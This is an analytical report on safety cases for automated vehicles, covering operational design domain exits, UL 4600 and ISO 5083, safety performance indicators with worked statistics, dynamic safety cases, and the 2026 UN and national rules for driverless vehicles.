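The old form is the easiest to support, and a company could complete it without testing the car in a storm. The new form covers the most but gives engineers little help in deciding what to test. York's form covers less, but it breaks the cloudburst scenario down into claims that engineers can test. It leaves others to decide what "sufficiently safe" means and excludes legal and ethical questions.

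The two newer forms therefore work well together. The stakeholders' constraints can define "sufficiently safe", and York's structure can show how the robotaxi meets them on both sides of the boundary. For example, the limit of one harmful event per 1,100 hours outside the ODD can be turned into a target for detection:

P(harm | outside) = d × a + (1 − d) × b

Here d is the share of time outside the ODD that the robotaxi detects, a is the risk per hour once it has detected the problem, and b is the risk per hour while it has not. If a is one harmful event per 10,000 hours and b is one per 100 hours, the robotaxi must detect at least 92% of its time outside the ODD.

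Unlisted conditions could make this target impossible to reach. If smoke and other unlisted conditions make up 10% of the time outside, and the robotaxi detects none of them, d cannot exceed 90% even if it detects every storm. The company could still meet the limit by making unnoticed exits less dangerous. If more cautious driving cut b to one harmful event per 125 hours, a d of 90% would be enough.

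These figures are invented, and a real company would find the 10% very hard to estimate. But York's form, unlike the old one, requires the company to state an assumption about unlisted conditions if it wants to put a number on the risk.

### What the standards require now

ISO has kept the environment in its definition of a safety case in ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), a technical specification for designing and testing an ADS. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) summarises the definition as proof of acceptable safety for specific features and environments. "Specific" ties the claim of safety to a particular environment, as "given" does in Def Stan 00-56. The specification exempts any ADS that was already in operation or under development when it was published in April 2025.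 ISO listed it for revision that December, so the definition could still change.

UL 4600 also keeps the old definition, but its detailed requirements go further. Each clause sets a requirement and then lists "prompt elements", topics for the developer to consider. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the prompts come in four grades, ranging from recommended to mandatory. Under the standard, a safety case should cover abnormal conditions, including ODD violations, infrastructure problems and the behaviour of other road users.

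A conscientious developer who follows UL 4600 would therefore probably already write something like York's second claim. But the standard's definition and part of its scope weigh against such a claim. For example, in GlobalSpec's extract from the standard, parking in a farm field is in scope "if within the item ODD". A robotaxi escaping a flood might need to park in a field even if its ODD doesn't include fields.

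ANSI's summary of the 2023 edition of UL 4600 says the lists of prompts are not exhaustive and that design teams are expected to add items relevant to their vehicle and its ODD. It calls the requirements necessary but "possibly not sufficient" for an acceptably complete safety case. UL 4600 also sets no pass mark for safety, so a developer could respond to a prompt about ODD exits with a weak fallback, and it would be up to the assessor to object.

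A company's top-level safety claim does not always specify the operating environment. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, told Mobility Engineering that its top-level claim was that its vehicles were "sufficiently safe to be on public roads". Taken literally, this includes public roads in a storm. If a company makes this claim to the public but supports it only for light rain, its argument has a gap, whichever definition it uses.

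Koopman has continued to press for the change. *Embodied AI Safety* (Koopman, 2025) extends the constraint-based approach to other machines that use machine learning in the physical world, including household robots and smart medical devices. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) compares the absence of unreasonable risk to food that is merely non-toxic, when people want edible food.

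In the same slides, Koopman gives an older-style definition of a safety case and asks who prevents misuse and who handles a departure from the specified environment. Koopman says a safety case must address these issues to be complete. This suggests that a developer could address much of the concern without new terminology, as York's guidance does, although the slides then repeat the 2024 definitions unchanged. James (2026) reported that Koopman was still presenting the book's argument at an industry conference in June 2026.

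The UL 4600 committee scheduled an online meeting for 23 April 2026 to discuss proposals and comments from a preliminary review, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The proposals included an annex with an example safety case. The notice mentions no proposal to change the definition. The example could still have a large effect, because developers are likely to copy its structure. If its main claim covers only operation within the ODD, many of their main claims probably will too.

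## Checking the safety case during operation

A runtime monitor checks one vehicle at one moment, so it can miss problems that are visible only in the records of a whole fleet. In an example from the scope of UL 4600 (UL, 2023), a developer excludes snow from the ODD but still has to plan for unforecast snow. The developer argues in the safety case that the vehicle can stop in its lane, and that snow is rare enough in the area for the extra risk from these stops to be acceptable.

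Suppose the developer expected vehicles across the fleet to stop for snow five times a year, but they stop forty times in the first winter. Every vehicle recognised the snow and stopped as designed, so none detected a fault. The developer's assumption about the weather was still wrong, and the developer can only discover this by counting the stops.

### What counts as a safety performance indicator

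UL 4600 requires developers to keep checking their safety case with safety performance indicators (SPIs). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measurement, a threshold and a claim in the safety case that is false if the measurement breaches the threshold.

A safety performance indicator (SPI) needs a threshold and a link to a safety claim. A camera that misses 1% of objects may be good enough if other sensors detect them, so the miss rate shows little about safety until the safety case states how good the camera has to be. Measurements with no link to a safety claim are ordinary performance indicators. For example, smooth cornering makes passengers comfortable, but it may have nothing to do with the crash rate.

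A claim can also be false while its indicator looks acceptable, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. For example, the fleet might stop for snow only five times in a year, as expected, but always just past a blind bend.

Lagging indicators count bad outcomes, such as crashes, while leading indicators count warning signs, such as unexpected fail-safe activations. UL 4600 does not let developers rely on lagging indicators alone. Indicators can also cover supporting work such as maintenance, for example by counting mistakes per thousand repairs.

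### An example with missed road-worker signals

Suppose a robotaxi company is worried that its cars will miss signals from road workers, perhaps because the training data included too few people in yellow clothing. It could write:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The cars miss a road worker's signal at most once per million miles |
| Indicator | Missed signals per million miles, counted by staff who review recordings of roadworks |
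| Threshold | 16 misses in 10 million miles |
| Action | Keep the cars away from roadworks until engineers have found and fixed the cause |

The threshold is higher than the ten misses that the claim allows because the count varies by chance. One miss in the first 100,000 miles looks like ten times the permitted rate, but a fleet exactly at the limit has about a 10% chance of at least one miss by then. If misses are independent and μ is the number expected at the limit, the chance of k or more is

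P(k or more) = 1 − Σ e^(−μ) μⁱ / i!, summed from i = 0 to k − 1

The next table sets each threshold so that a fleet exactly at the limit has less than a 5% chance of reaching it.

| Fleet miles | Misses expected at the limit | Threshold | Chance of a breach if the true rate is double the limit | Chance if it is five times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 4 | 14% | 73% |
| 5 million | 5 | 10 | 54% | Over 99% |
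| 10 million | 10 | 16 | 84% | Over 99% |
| 20 million | 20 | 29 | 97% | Over 99% |

The company therefore needs about 10 million miles to have a good chance of noticing that its cars miss twice as many signals as it claimed. A thousand cars that each drive 150 miles a day would cover that distance in about ten weeks, while one car would take about 180 years.

Rarer events take much longer to check. Koopman and Kane describe a budget of one incident of a particular type per 100 million kilometres, so a single incident could be the one the budget allows. The equivalent test would take a billion kilometres, or about 620 million miles. That is more than twice the distance Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026, so leading indicators matter a great deal for serious crashes.

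The count also has to be accurate. A car usually doesn't detect that it has missed a signal, so the company relies on reviewers, complaints and reports from road crews. If these sources reveal only half the misses, a fleet at twice the limit will appear to be exactly at the limit. Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. With a new test every week and a 5% false alarm rate per test, a fleet at the limit would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

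The company can act before it has statistical proof. If the first two recordings both show workers in yellow jackets, engineers can slow the cars near roadworks that day, then collect more images and retrain the network. Ratiu and colleagues describe responses such as lowering speeds, keeping vehicles out of certain areas and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet.

### Choosing which claims to measure

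A full safety case has too many claims for each to have its own indicator. *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* (Laxman, Jiby and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with the claims that experts doubt. The paper tries this on a safety case for a feature that steers a car through construction zones.

Experts gave each low-level claim two scores from 0 to 1, one for how far they accepted it (D) and one for how much information they had (C). The method converts these into belief, disbelief and uncertainty:

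belief = (C − 1)/2 + D

disbelief = (C + 1)/2 − D

uncertainty = 1 − belief − disbelief

For the claim that the car first detects an object early enough to avoid it, D was 0.5 and C was 0.6. This gives a belief of 0.3, a disbelief of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.4. With a limit of 0.2 on uncertainty, the method flagged three of the five low-level claims. Engineers then look for arguments or evidence to settle each flagged claim, and define an SPI for any claim that only data from the road could settle.

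The scores are more useful for ranking claims than as probabilities. The method multiplies beliefs together as it moves from supporting claims to the overall claim of safe passage, so belief in that overall claim came out below 2%.

Indicators can also fail, so Ratiu and colleagues add "meta-SPIs" to check them. One records every loss that occurs without an earlier breach of a lower-level indicator. If a robotaxi hits a road worker while its missed-signal count is within the threshold, the meta-SPI shows that the company's indicators gave no warning.

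### Dynamic safety cases

Engineers had to update safety cases long before autonomous vehicles existed. According to *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, standards required revisions but gave little advice on making them, although one change can require many others. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed that engineers manage the safety case throughout the system's life, with monitoring that can prompt changes to the argument.

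*Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) uses the broader term "dynamic assurance case", which can also cover properties such as security. Engineers reassess their confidence in the case after every change and use the result to decide whether the system may keep operating.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, show the calculation for an aircraft that taxis by itself. One safeguard switches off the camera-based steering when it becomes unreliable. In their invented example, it worked in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. Operators later delay the switch-off to get aircraft off the runway sooner, and the safeguard then fails in 4 of 10 taxi operations. The updated estimate is

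(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 71%

The same data raise the estimated chance of obscured runway markings from 5% to 6.7%. Together, these changes raise the probability that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway by 49%, from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 operations, although the official risk category is still "low". If operators also delay the emergency braking, the probability reaches 24 per 100,000, 15 times the approved level and above the target. The risk could rise this much before any aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai call such a gradual loss of safety margin "practical drift".

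However, ten operations are a very small sample. Denney and Pai set a threshold of two failures in ten, but a safeguard that still worked 75% of the time would fail more than twice in 47% of such samples and four or more times in 22%. The calculation therefore gives an early warning, but it doesn't prove that anything has changed.

Operators also need a rule for acting on the result. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) distinguishes updates during a mission from updates between missions. If the estimated risk of an accident rises but stays below the target, operators can improve the weak safeguard or accept the risk. If it rises above the target, the paper's rules generally call for operation to stop.

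### Certificates with conditions

A conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, lets a system check its safety guarantees within a single trip. Before release, engineers approve a set of guarantees, each with conditions. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture* describes how monitors then collect evidence from the system itself and guarantees from the systems it works with. If the conditions hold, the system can offer further guarantees to other systems.

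Suppose engineers certify a lorry to follow another at 10 metres if the road is dry and the lorry in front is guaranteed to send a braking warning within a tenth of a second. Without that guarantee, or on a wet road, it must keep 60 metres back. When rain starts, the 10-metre certification no longer applies and the lorry drops back to 60 metres. *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems* applies a related method to vehicles driving in convoy.

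| | Fixed before release | Calculated in operation | What the result can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety performance indicator | Claim, measurement and threshold | Whether there is a breach | Whether developers still accept the claim |
| Dynamic safety case | Initial argument and approved level of risk | New estimates of risk or confidence | The argument, the system, or permission to operate |
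| Conditional certificate | Every guarantee and its conditions | Which conditions hold now | Which approved behaviour the system uses |

A conditional certificate is the easiest of the three to approve, because the vehicle only chooses between options that engineers have already analysed. Like a written ODD, it does not cover hazards that engineers left out. If no condition mentions oil on the road, the lorry will stay at 10 metres even when the road is oily.

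### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Practical applications of dynamic safety cases remain scarce, according to *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which covers robots that work alongside people. Software such as nLoop, described in *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop*, can already link indicators to claims and update each claim's status.

Diemert describes a more complete process for safe.trAIn, an AI-based rail control system. New test evidence enters the assurance case automatically, indicators check claims about the transparency of the AI model, and an independent authority assesses each version, focusing on the latest changes. Diemert's own method, Certus, lets engineers express confidence in words such as "very high belief" and make that confidence depend on indicators.

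According to *CUBICS* (2026), most monitoring only checks whether the system has violated a limit and does not estimate how likely a failure is. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify this in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. They tested a detector for construction cones in a driving simulator. Before the simulated drives, the detector had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones (95.7%), which supported a claim that it performs well enough.

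During the drives, a monitor examined ten camera frames at a time. A frame counted as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. With r good frames and s violations, the evidence from each group is

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. If four of the ten frames had violations, belief would fall to 0.50 and disbelief would rise to 0.33. The method then combines this result with the earlier confidence in the claim, which rises slowly with good frames but falls immediately with violations.

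This penalty is deliberate. Without it, adding ten failures to the original counts would have lowered the success rate only from 95.7% to 95.3%, and a sudden problem could have gone unnoticed.

In one drive, the detector missed several cones, probably because they blocked one another from view. Confidence in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly. A drive with repeated violations ended with lower belief and less uncertainty, and one without violations ended with higher belief. A short night drive left the claim uncertain because it produced too little evidence.

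The trial shows that the calculation responds as intended, but not that it would make a car safer. The simulator supplied the true position of every cone, which a real car would not have. The method also treats successive groups of frames as independent, although they may show the same cones in the same light, so its confidence could rise too quickly. Herd and colleagues leave this correlation to future work.

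### Learning after release

Denney and colleagues summarise the traditional view that if a safety argument needs updating after operation begins, it was invalid from the start. This is a serious objection for robotaxis, because other people on the road bear the risk while the company learns. A company in a hurry could release its cars early, wait for breaches, and present each revision as evidence that its process works.

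Suppose the cars miss signals at five times the permitted rate. A fleet of 1,000 would probably breach the threshold within a week, after about five misses. If engineers then needed four weeks to find and fix the cause, and the cars kept driving as before, the fleet would miss about 21 more signals. A fleet of 100 would miss about two in the same four weeks. Starting with a small fleet therefore limits the harm from a mistaken safety case, although the first million miles take ten times as long.

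A fixed safety argument goes out of date. UL 4600 covers changes to the environment, to types of object and to people's behaviour. For example, a safety case that was sound at release may no longer be sound if a road authority changes its workers' jackets from orange to yellow a year later. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney says a safety case should be "an active document" that engineers update as they learn more about hazards and how well their safeguards work.

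This reply is convincing for conditions that change after release. It is much weaker if road workers wore yellow all along, because the company could have discovered that by visiting a few building sites. For each revision, an assessor could ask when the condition first arose and why the earlier analysis missed it. A long list of conditions that existed before release would suggest that the company released its cars too soon.

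A company could also respond to a breach by loosening the threshold rather than fixing the car. After 16 misses in 10 million miles, it could change the claim to two misses per million miles and no longer be in breach. Denney and Pai guard against a similar problem by continuing to count failures against the original requirement even after operators relax the safeguard. A sensible rule would let the company tighten limits at once but require independent approval to loosen them.

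If the heavy-tail argument is right, some dangers will remain unknown at release no matter how carefully the developer prepares. That justifies updating the vehicle after release. But under Koopman and Widen's proposed definitions, a promise to fix problems later cannot replace evidence that the vehicle meets its safety constraints on the first day of operation.

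## How vehicle regulations word the duty to stay within limits

A company can usually choose whether to follow an industry standard, but it must meet the regulations of any country where it sells or operates vehicles. Regulators have added several newer safety ideas to their rules, including the safety case and monitoring after release. Some rules also require the vehicle itself to recognise its limits, but they are much vaguer about how well it must do this and where it should stop afterwards.

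### The new UN rules and when they apply

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, a UN forum on vehicle regulation, adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles. The rules come in two parallel texts because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 treaty, and countries apply it through their own laws. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company Autocrypt, the Global Technical Regulation suits both countries that approve vehicles before sale and countries that let manufacturers certify their own.

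News reports disagree about when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected them to enter into force in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. The formal notice supports the later date for Regulation No. 185. The UN Secretary-General notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July, and they have six months from then to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. It will not apply in any country that has objected.

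The global technical regulation has no single starting date. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 treaty should start a process to adopt all or part of it. A country that decides it cannot do so must give WP.29 its reasons in writing.

### The main terms in the UN rules

GlobalAutoRegs gives the UN definition of the ODD as "the conditions under which an Automated Driving System feature is designed to operate". The definition applies to a feature rather than a whole vehicle, so a car's motorway and parking features could have different limits, and the car could leave one feature's ODD while still inside the other's.

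The rules require an ADS to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. They do not express this as a number. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a July 2026 proposal for the accompanying guidance, under which the careful driver is a general point of comparison and manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply it in each country.

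This leaves manufacturers a lot of freedom. One company might assume that a careful driver reacts in 0.75 seconds and another 1.5 seconds. At 65 mph, the car travels about 22 metres further before braking in the second case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, objects that nobody can yet measure the comparison and would prefer to rely on the absence of unreasonable risk alone, but that is no easier to measure.

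Under the UN rules, a safety case must show that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft. The case must cover the whole driving task and consist of claims, arguments and evidence. The draft also called for an independent review, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the draft did not specify whether the reviewer could work for the manufacturer.

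In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). An authority therefore needs staff who can find the weak points in a manufacturer's safety case. The industry group claims that no country has the expertise to assess safety cases in the depth the rules call for. The group has an interest in lighter reviews, but its concern is plausible because few authorities have assessed a driverless vehicle.

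The UN rules specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, the stopped state that a fallback is meant to achieve. According to draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the rules do not specify how the vehicle should reach that state or where it should stop.

### Leaving the ODD with and without a fallback user

The UN rules distinguish features that rely on a "fallback user", a person who takes over when asked, from features that do not. A feature with a fallback user must check that this person is ready before it hands over control. In the draft, this included checking that the person was awake and correctly seated. If nobody is available or the user does not respond, the vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition by itself. A feature without a fallback user must always do so.

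A sudden ODD exit is a problem for a feature that relies on a fallback user, because drivers can need about 35 seconds to take over and a cloudburst may not leave them that long. In September 2026, according to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed an amendment that would require the vehicle to go straight to a mitigated risk condition if it had too little time for a handover or could not complete one.

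The same group wants the ADS to keep safe control until the handover is complete and to reduce its steering and braking gradually as the person takes over. Any film playing on the car's screen would stop when the handover begins. These changes are sensible because, without them, a manufacturer could interpret the rules as allowing a car to start a handover in a storm and leave an unprepared person in charge.

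### Where a driverless vehicle must stop

An earlier draft of the guidance suggested that driverless features could meet a lower standard for stopping than features with a fallback user. The standards body SAE objected in April 2026 and proposed requiring both kinds to aim to stop in a safe location and follow traffic rules after an ODD exit (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). A few days later, experts recommended dropping a related explanation of how fallbacks differ between the two kinds. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafting group had not fully explored the question and left it to the next phase of work.

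"Aim to" is a weak requirement, because a vehicle can aim for the hard shoulder and still stop in a traffic lane. The reporting rules do little to strengthen it, since manufacturers do not have to report a vehicle that reaches its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place. In July, the drafters added an example of a reportable failure, in which the ADS does not reach a safe state in the way set out in the manufacturer's safety case. They also removed text about the chosen location and postponed the question of what to do when that location contributes to a collision.

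Suppose a manufacturer's safety case states that its robotaxi will respond to heavy rain by stopping in its lane. If the robotaxi does this on a motorway, it has followed the documented response, so the example does not apply. This is the same circularity that Smith found in SAE's definition. An authority could prevent it by rejecting the response, but only if it noticed the problem when assessing the safety case.

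Canada has since proposed listing the lane, the shoulder and a parking spot as possible resting positions. The proposal would also require the ADS to select a mitigated risk condition, not just try to reach one. The selection requirement would help because an assessor could then ask why the ADS selected the lane when the shoulder was free.

### When a new city needs a new argument

Under the draft guidance, moving robotaxis to a new city with the same types of road, speed limits and weather might not require a change to the ODD, provided the manufacturer has considered the conditions there. But if the traffic laws or the behaviour of other road users differ from those the ADS has been shown to handle, the manufacturer must amend the safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

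According to GlobalAutoRegs, WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, noted that the ODD does not include a definition of traffic behaviour, so the earlier wording was wrong. For example, drivers in the new city might routinely turn left across oncoming traffic just as the light goes green. An ODD monitor that checks roads and weather would not raise an alarm, even though the robotaxi had never encountered this habit.

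The industry group accepts that manufacturers should state their ODD clearly, but does not want every small change to require full recertification. A fair compromise might be to review only the claims that the change affects. For the new city, this would include the claims about junctions but probably not those about braking.

### What manufacturers must report

Manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles after release and report what they find. The draft global regulation distinguished "significant" from "critical" occurrences. Its thresholds included an injury needing medical attention and damage that required a tow. The industry group argues that these thresholds are too broad, because someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy might count as injured, and slight damage to a sensor can leave an automated car unable to drive.

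The guidance also describes operation outside the ODD, apparently as another event for manufacturers to report. An earlier draft called this a "violation", but GlobalAutoRegs reports that a subgroup agreed after negotiations to call it a "failure to meet the ODD conditions" instead. "Violation" suggests somebody broke a rule, but a storm can take a vehicle outside its ODD without any mistake by the vehicle or its maker. The neutral wording may make companies more willing to report such events.

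However, the new phrase covers very different responses. One robotaxi might detect a storm within two seconds and slow down, while another drives on at full speed for 20 minutes, yet both have failed to meet the ODD conditions. A useful report would include how long the vehicle took to detect that it had left its ODD. To measure this, the manufacturer would need another source of information, such as weather radar, because a vehicle that never detects a storm cannot record when it began.

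SAE also proposed that performance problems should count as an unreasonable risk only if their frequency and severity present such a risk "within the declared ODD". This is reasonable because poor driving in snow is not in itself a defect if the manufacturer has excluded snow. But the wording could also leave out a failure to recognise that snow has started. In the earlier invented example, where ten of a robotaxi's eleven harmful events happen outside its ODD, a test restricted to the ODD would count only one.

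It would also reward manufacturers for declaring a narrow ODD, since fewer problems would then count. A better rule would require the ADS to recognize the boundary while it is still inside the ODD. The rest of the UN framework is compatible with such a rule. A European Commission proposal on confirmatory testing, in which authorities check a manufacturer's claims for themselves, would allow tests inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it.

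The Commission has also presented research on safety performance indicators, using US driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The research reported results for two measures. Distance to the vehicle in front would rank a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with about 83% for time to collision, which also takes speed into account. Such indicators can give early warning of collisions, but they would reveal an unnoticed ODD exit only if another vehicle were close.

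### Limits on more than crash risk

The UN rules include several requirements that resemble the safety constraints Koopman and Widen proposed. One requirement forbids unreasonable disruption to traffic, which could cover a robotaxi that blocks a junction. The UK proposed guidance saying that normal driving, such as joining a motorway or waiting to turn, does not break this requirement even if other drivers have to slow down.

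The ADS must also have a strategy for detecting and following instructions from "road safety agents", such as police officers. These instructions can include giving way, moving out of the way or avoiding a road. To follow them, the manufacturer may use remote staff or let the agent drive the vehicle. This requirement addresses much of the trouble that San Francisco's fire crews reported, although a strategy that depends on remote staff could fail in a power cut. The UK has suggested considering rules for what an ADS must do when it does not receive the expected remote support.

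The draft also covered what a vehicle must do after a collision, the situation in which the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. The vehicle's duties included "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent". The industry group objects that help may take a long time to arrive in some parts of the US. That objection is fair for a minor crash on a fast road, but the Cruise case shows why the vehicle should not decide alone whether to move.

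In May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures asked the UN drafters to include animals in the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. They noted that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour, and agreed to return to the question in July.

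### Rules in Europe, China and the United States

The table compares the UN regulation with the other main sets of rules.

| Rules | Position in December 2026 | Main safety test |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force | No unreasonable risk, and at least as good as a competent and careful driver |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | No more risk than a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle |
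| German rules for level 4 | In force | No danger to life or limb, if taken literally |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed | Principles that aim for at least the safety of careful and competent drivers |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Applies to new types from July 2027 | Detailed requirements for levels 3 and 4 |
| US federal rules | Voluntary guidance, with compulsory crash reports | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles |

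*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. Its current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. In Germany, a separate ordinance, the AFGBV, covers permits to test and operate level 4 vehicles.

*Automated vehicles* (2026) combines the definitions in EU, German and Swiss law. Under the combined definition, an automated driving system (ADS) must be able, without help, to drive within its operational design domain (ODD), obey traffic rules, and recognise both technical malfunctions and the limits of its ODD. Older safety standards relied on a person to recognise these. The ADS must also control foreseeable traffic situations, but this requirement applies only within its operating range. The definition does not state how reliably the ADS must recognise a limit, so a vehicle that fails to detect one storm in twenty might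 or might not comply.

The UK government could amend the safety principles under its existing act to include a specific duty to detect an ODD exit, without a new act of Parliament.

China published GB 44721:2026, its compulsory national standard, on 30 July 2026. It will apply to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's industry ministry says the standard covers the core of the UN rules and adds more detail for each level of automation, according to the Beijing Daily (北京日报) report *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026). The standard also adds standard test scenarios and, to prevent misuse, requirements to train and inform users.

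The Chinese standard is much more specific than the UN rules about where to stop. GlobalAutoRegs reports that if the user of a level 3 vehicle does not take over, the vehicle must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe to reach. It must also be able to change lanes. A level 4 vehicle must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is.

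This order of preference suits a robotaxi caught in a storm, but it is less suitable after a collision, when driving to the roadside could drag someone trapped underneath. A manufacturer would need a separate rule to keep the vehicle still in that case, like the one in the UN draft.

The United States belongs to the 1998 treaty and supported the UN rules, which do not automatically change US law. Federal safety standards must be objective and measurable, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. The industry group supports the global regulation in principle but says NHTSA has no legal power to review a safety case before a vehicle goes on sale. It suggests NHTSA could require the documents and audit them after the vehicle is on sale. This would fit US practice better, but the public would face the risk before anyone outside the company had checked the safety case.

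For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026, and the updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, emergency crews and behaviour after a crash. In 2026, NHTSA also asked for approval to continue its compulsory crash reporting rules for three more years, while requiring less of companies and focusing more on safety-critical information.

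### Relative and absolute safety

Before the UN adopted its new rules, Nolte and colleagues examined how UN, EU, German and UK rules used the words "safety" and "risk". They found that UN Regulation No. 157, which covers level 3 vehicles, and the EU's 2022 regulation defined only "unreasonable" risk, not risk itself. Both defined it as a higher overall risk to people in the vehicle and other road users than a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle would pose.

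Nolte and colleagues distinguish relative safety, which allows some risk, from absolute safety, which allows none. Engineers generally use the relative meaning, but the public and lawyers may use the absolute one, since a dictionary can define safety simply as not being in danger. A regulation that uses the absolute meaning creates legal uncertainty for developers.

The UN and EU texts use the relative meaning of safety. For example, Regulation No. 157 refers to collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", which allows for other collisions. The German provision against endangering anyone's life or limb is closer to the absolute meaning.

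The 2026 UN rules make part of this review out of date. They cover vehicles with no fallback user, which Regulation No. 157 did not, and they require a safety case in which a manufacturer can state what risks it has considered. Their separate requirements on traffic disruption and road safety agents also address some harms that a comparison of injury risk would miss. But the rules still use the comparison with a careful driver, which leaves the problem of deciding how much risk that driver would cause.

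The new rules may be a step backwards on absolute safety. The draft required that the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause collisions". The industry group argues that no driving system can guarantee this, because sensors can be blocked, people are unpredictable and vehicles need distance to stop. But the word "cause" makes the rule narrower than a ban on all collisions, since a robotaxi that another driver hits from behind usually didn't cause the collision.

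SAE proposed guidance that would make the rule more practical. If an ADS helped cause a collision during testing, the manufacturer would have to identify the causes and show that it had dealt with them before approval. This would replace a promise that is impossible to keep with a duty to investigate and correct mistakes. Putting that duty in the regulation itself would be clearer, because the guidance cannot change what the regulation requires.

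WP.29 may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A second phase of work, on the rules themselves, starts in The Hague on 7 December 2026, with proposals due by January 2029. Its topics include how to describe an ODD, what a safety case must contain and what a vehicle must do after it reaches a mitigated risk condition.

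## The same problem in aircraft, ships, medical devices, military systems and large AI models

Other industries, like carmakers, certify machines for stated conditions and trust people to keep them there. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that safety cases rely on the system operating in environments similar to those its designers considered. Doctors, pilots, ships' captains and military commanders have traditionally made sure that it does. As machines take over that job, each field is handling the change differently, and some of their solutions would also help with robotaxis.

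### Medical devices

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, uses the term "intended use" for roughly what the car industry calls the ODD. It means the use described in the manufacturer's specifications and instructions, which typically covers the medical condition, the patients, the users and the place of use. If a manufacturer sells software for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays of adults, children are outside the software's intended use, and the manufacturer relies on hospital staff not to use it on them.

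The standard also requires manufacturers to analyse reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is unintended use that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, a busy hospital with no equivalent tool for children might well run children's X-rays through the adult software. The manufacturer therefore has to consider this risk, whereas a safety case limited to a "given application" could leave it out.

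ISO 14971 also ranks the ways to reduce a risk. Manufacturers should make the design safe where they can, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings and training last. In the X-ray example, they could also train the software on children's images, make it reject images of patients recorded as under 18, or print a warning in the manual. By this ranking, telling drivers to use Autosteer only on certain roads is the weakest kind of protection.

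A device can easily check a patient's age because hospitals record it, but other limits are harder to check. For example, an insulin pump that sets its own dose relies on a glucose sensor, which could come loose while the patient is asleep. The pump then has to detect, without a doctor watching, that the readings are no longer plausible. It also can't switch off, because some patients need insulin continuously. A cautious preset dose and an alarm would probably be a better fallback.

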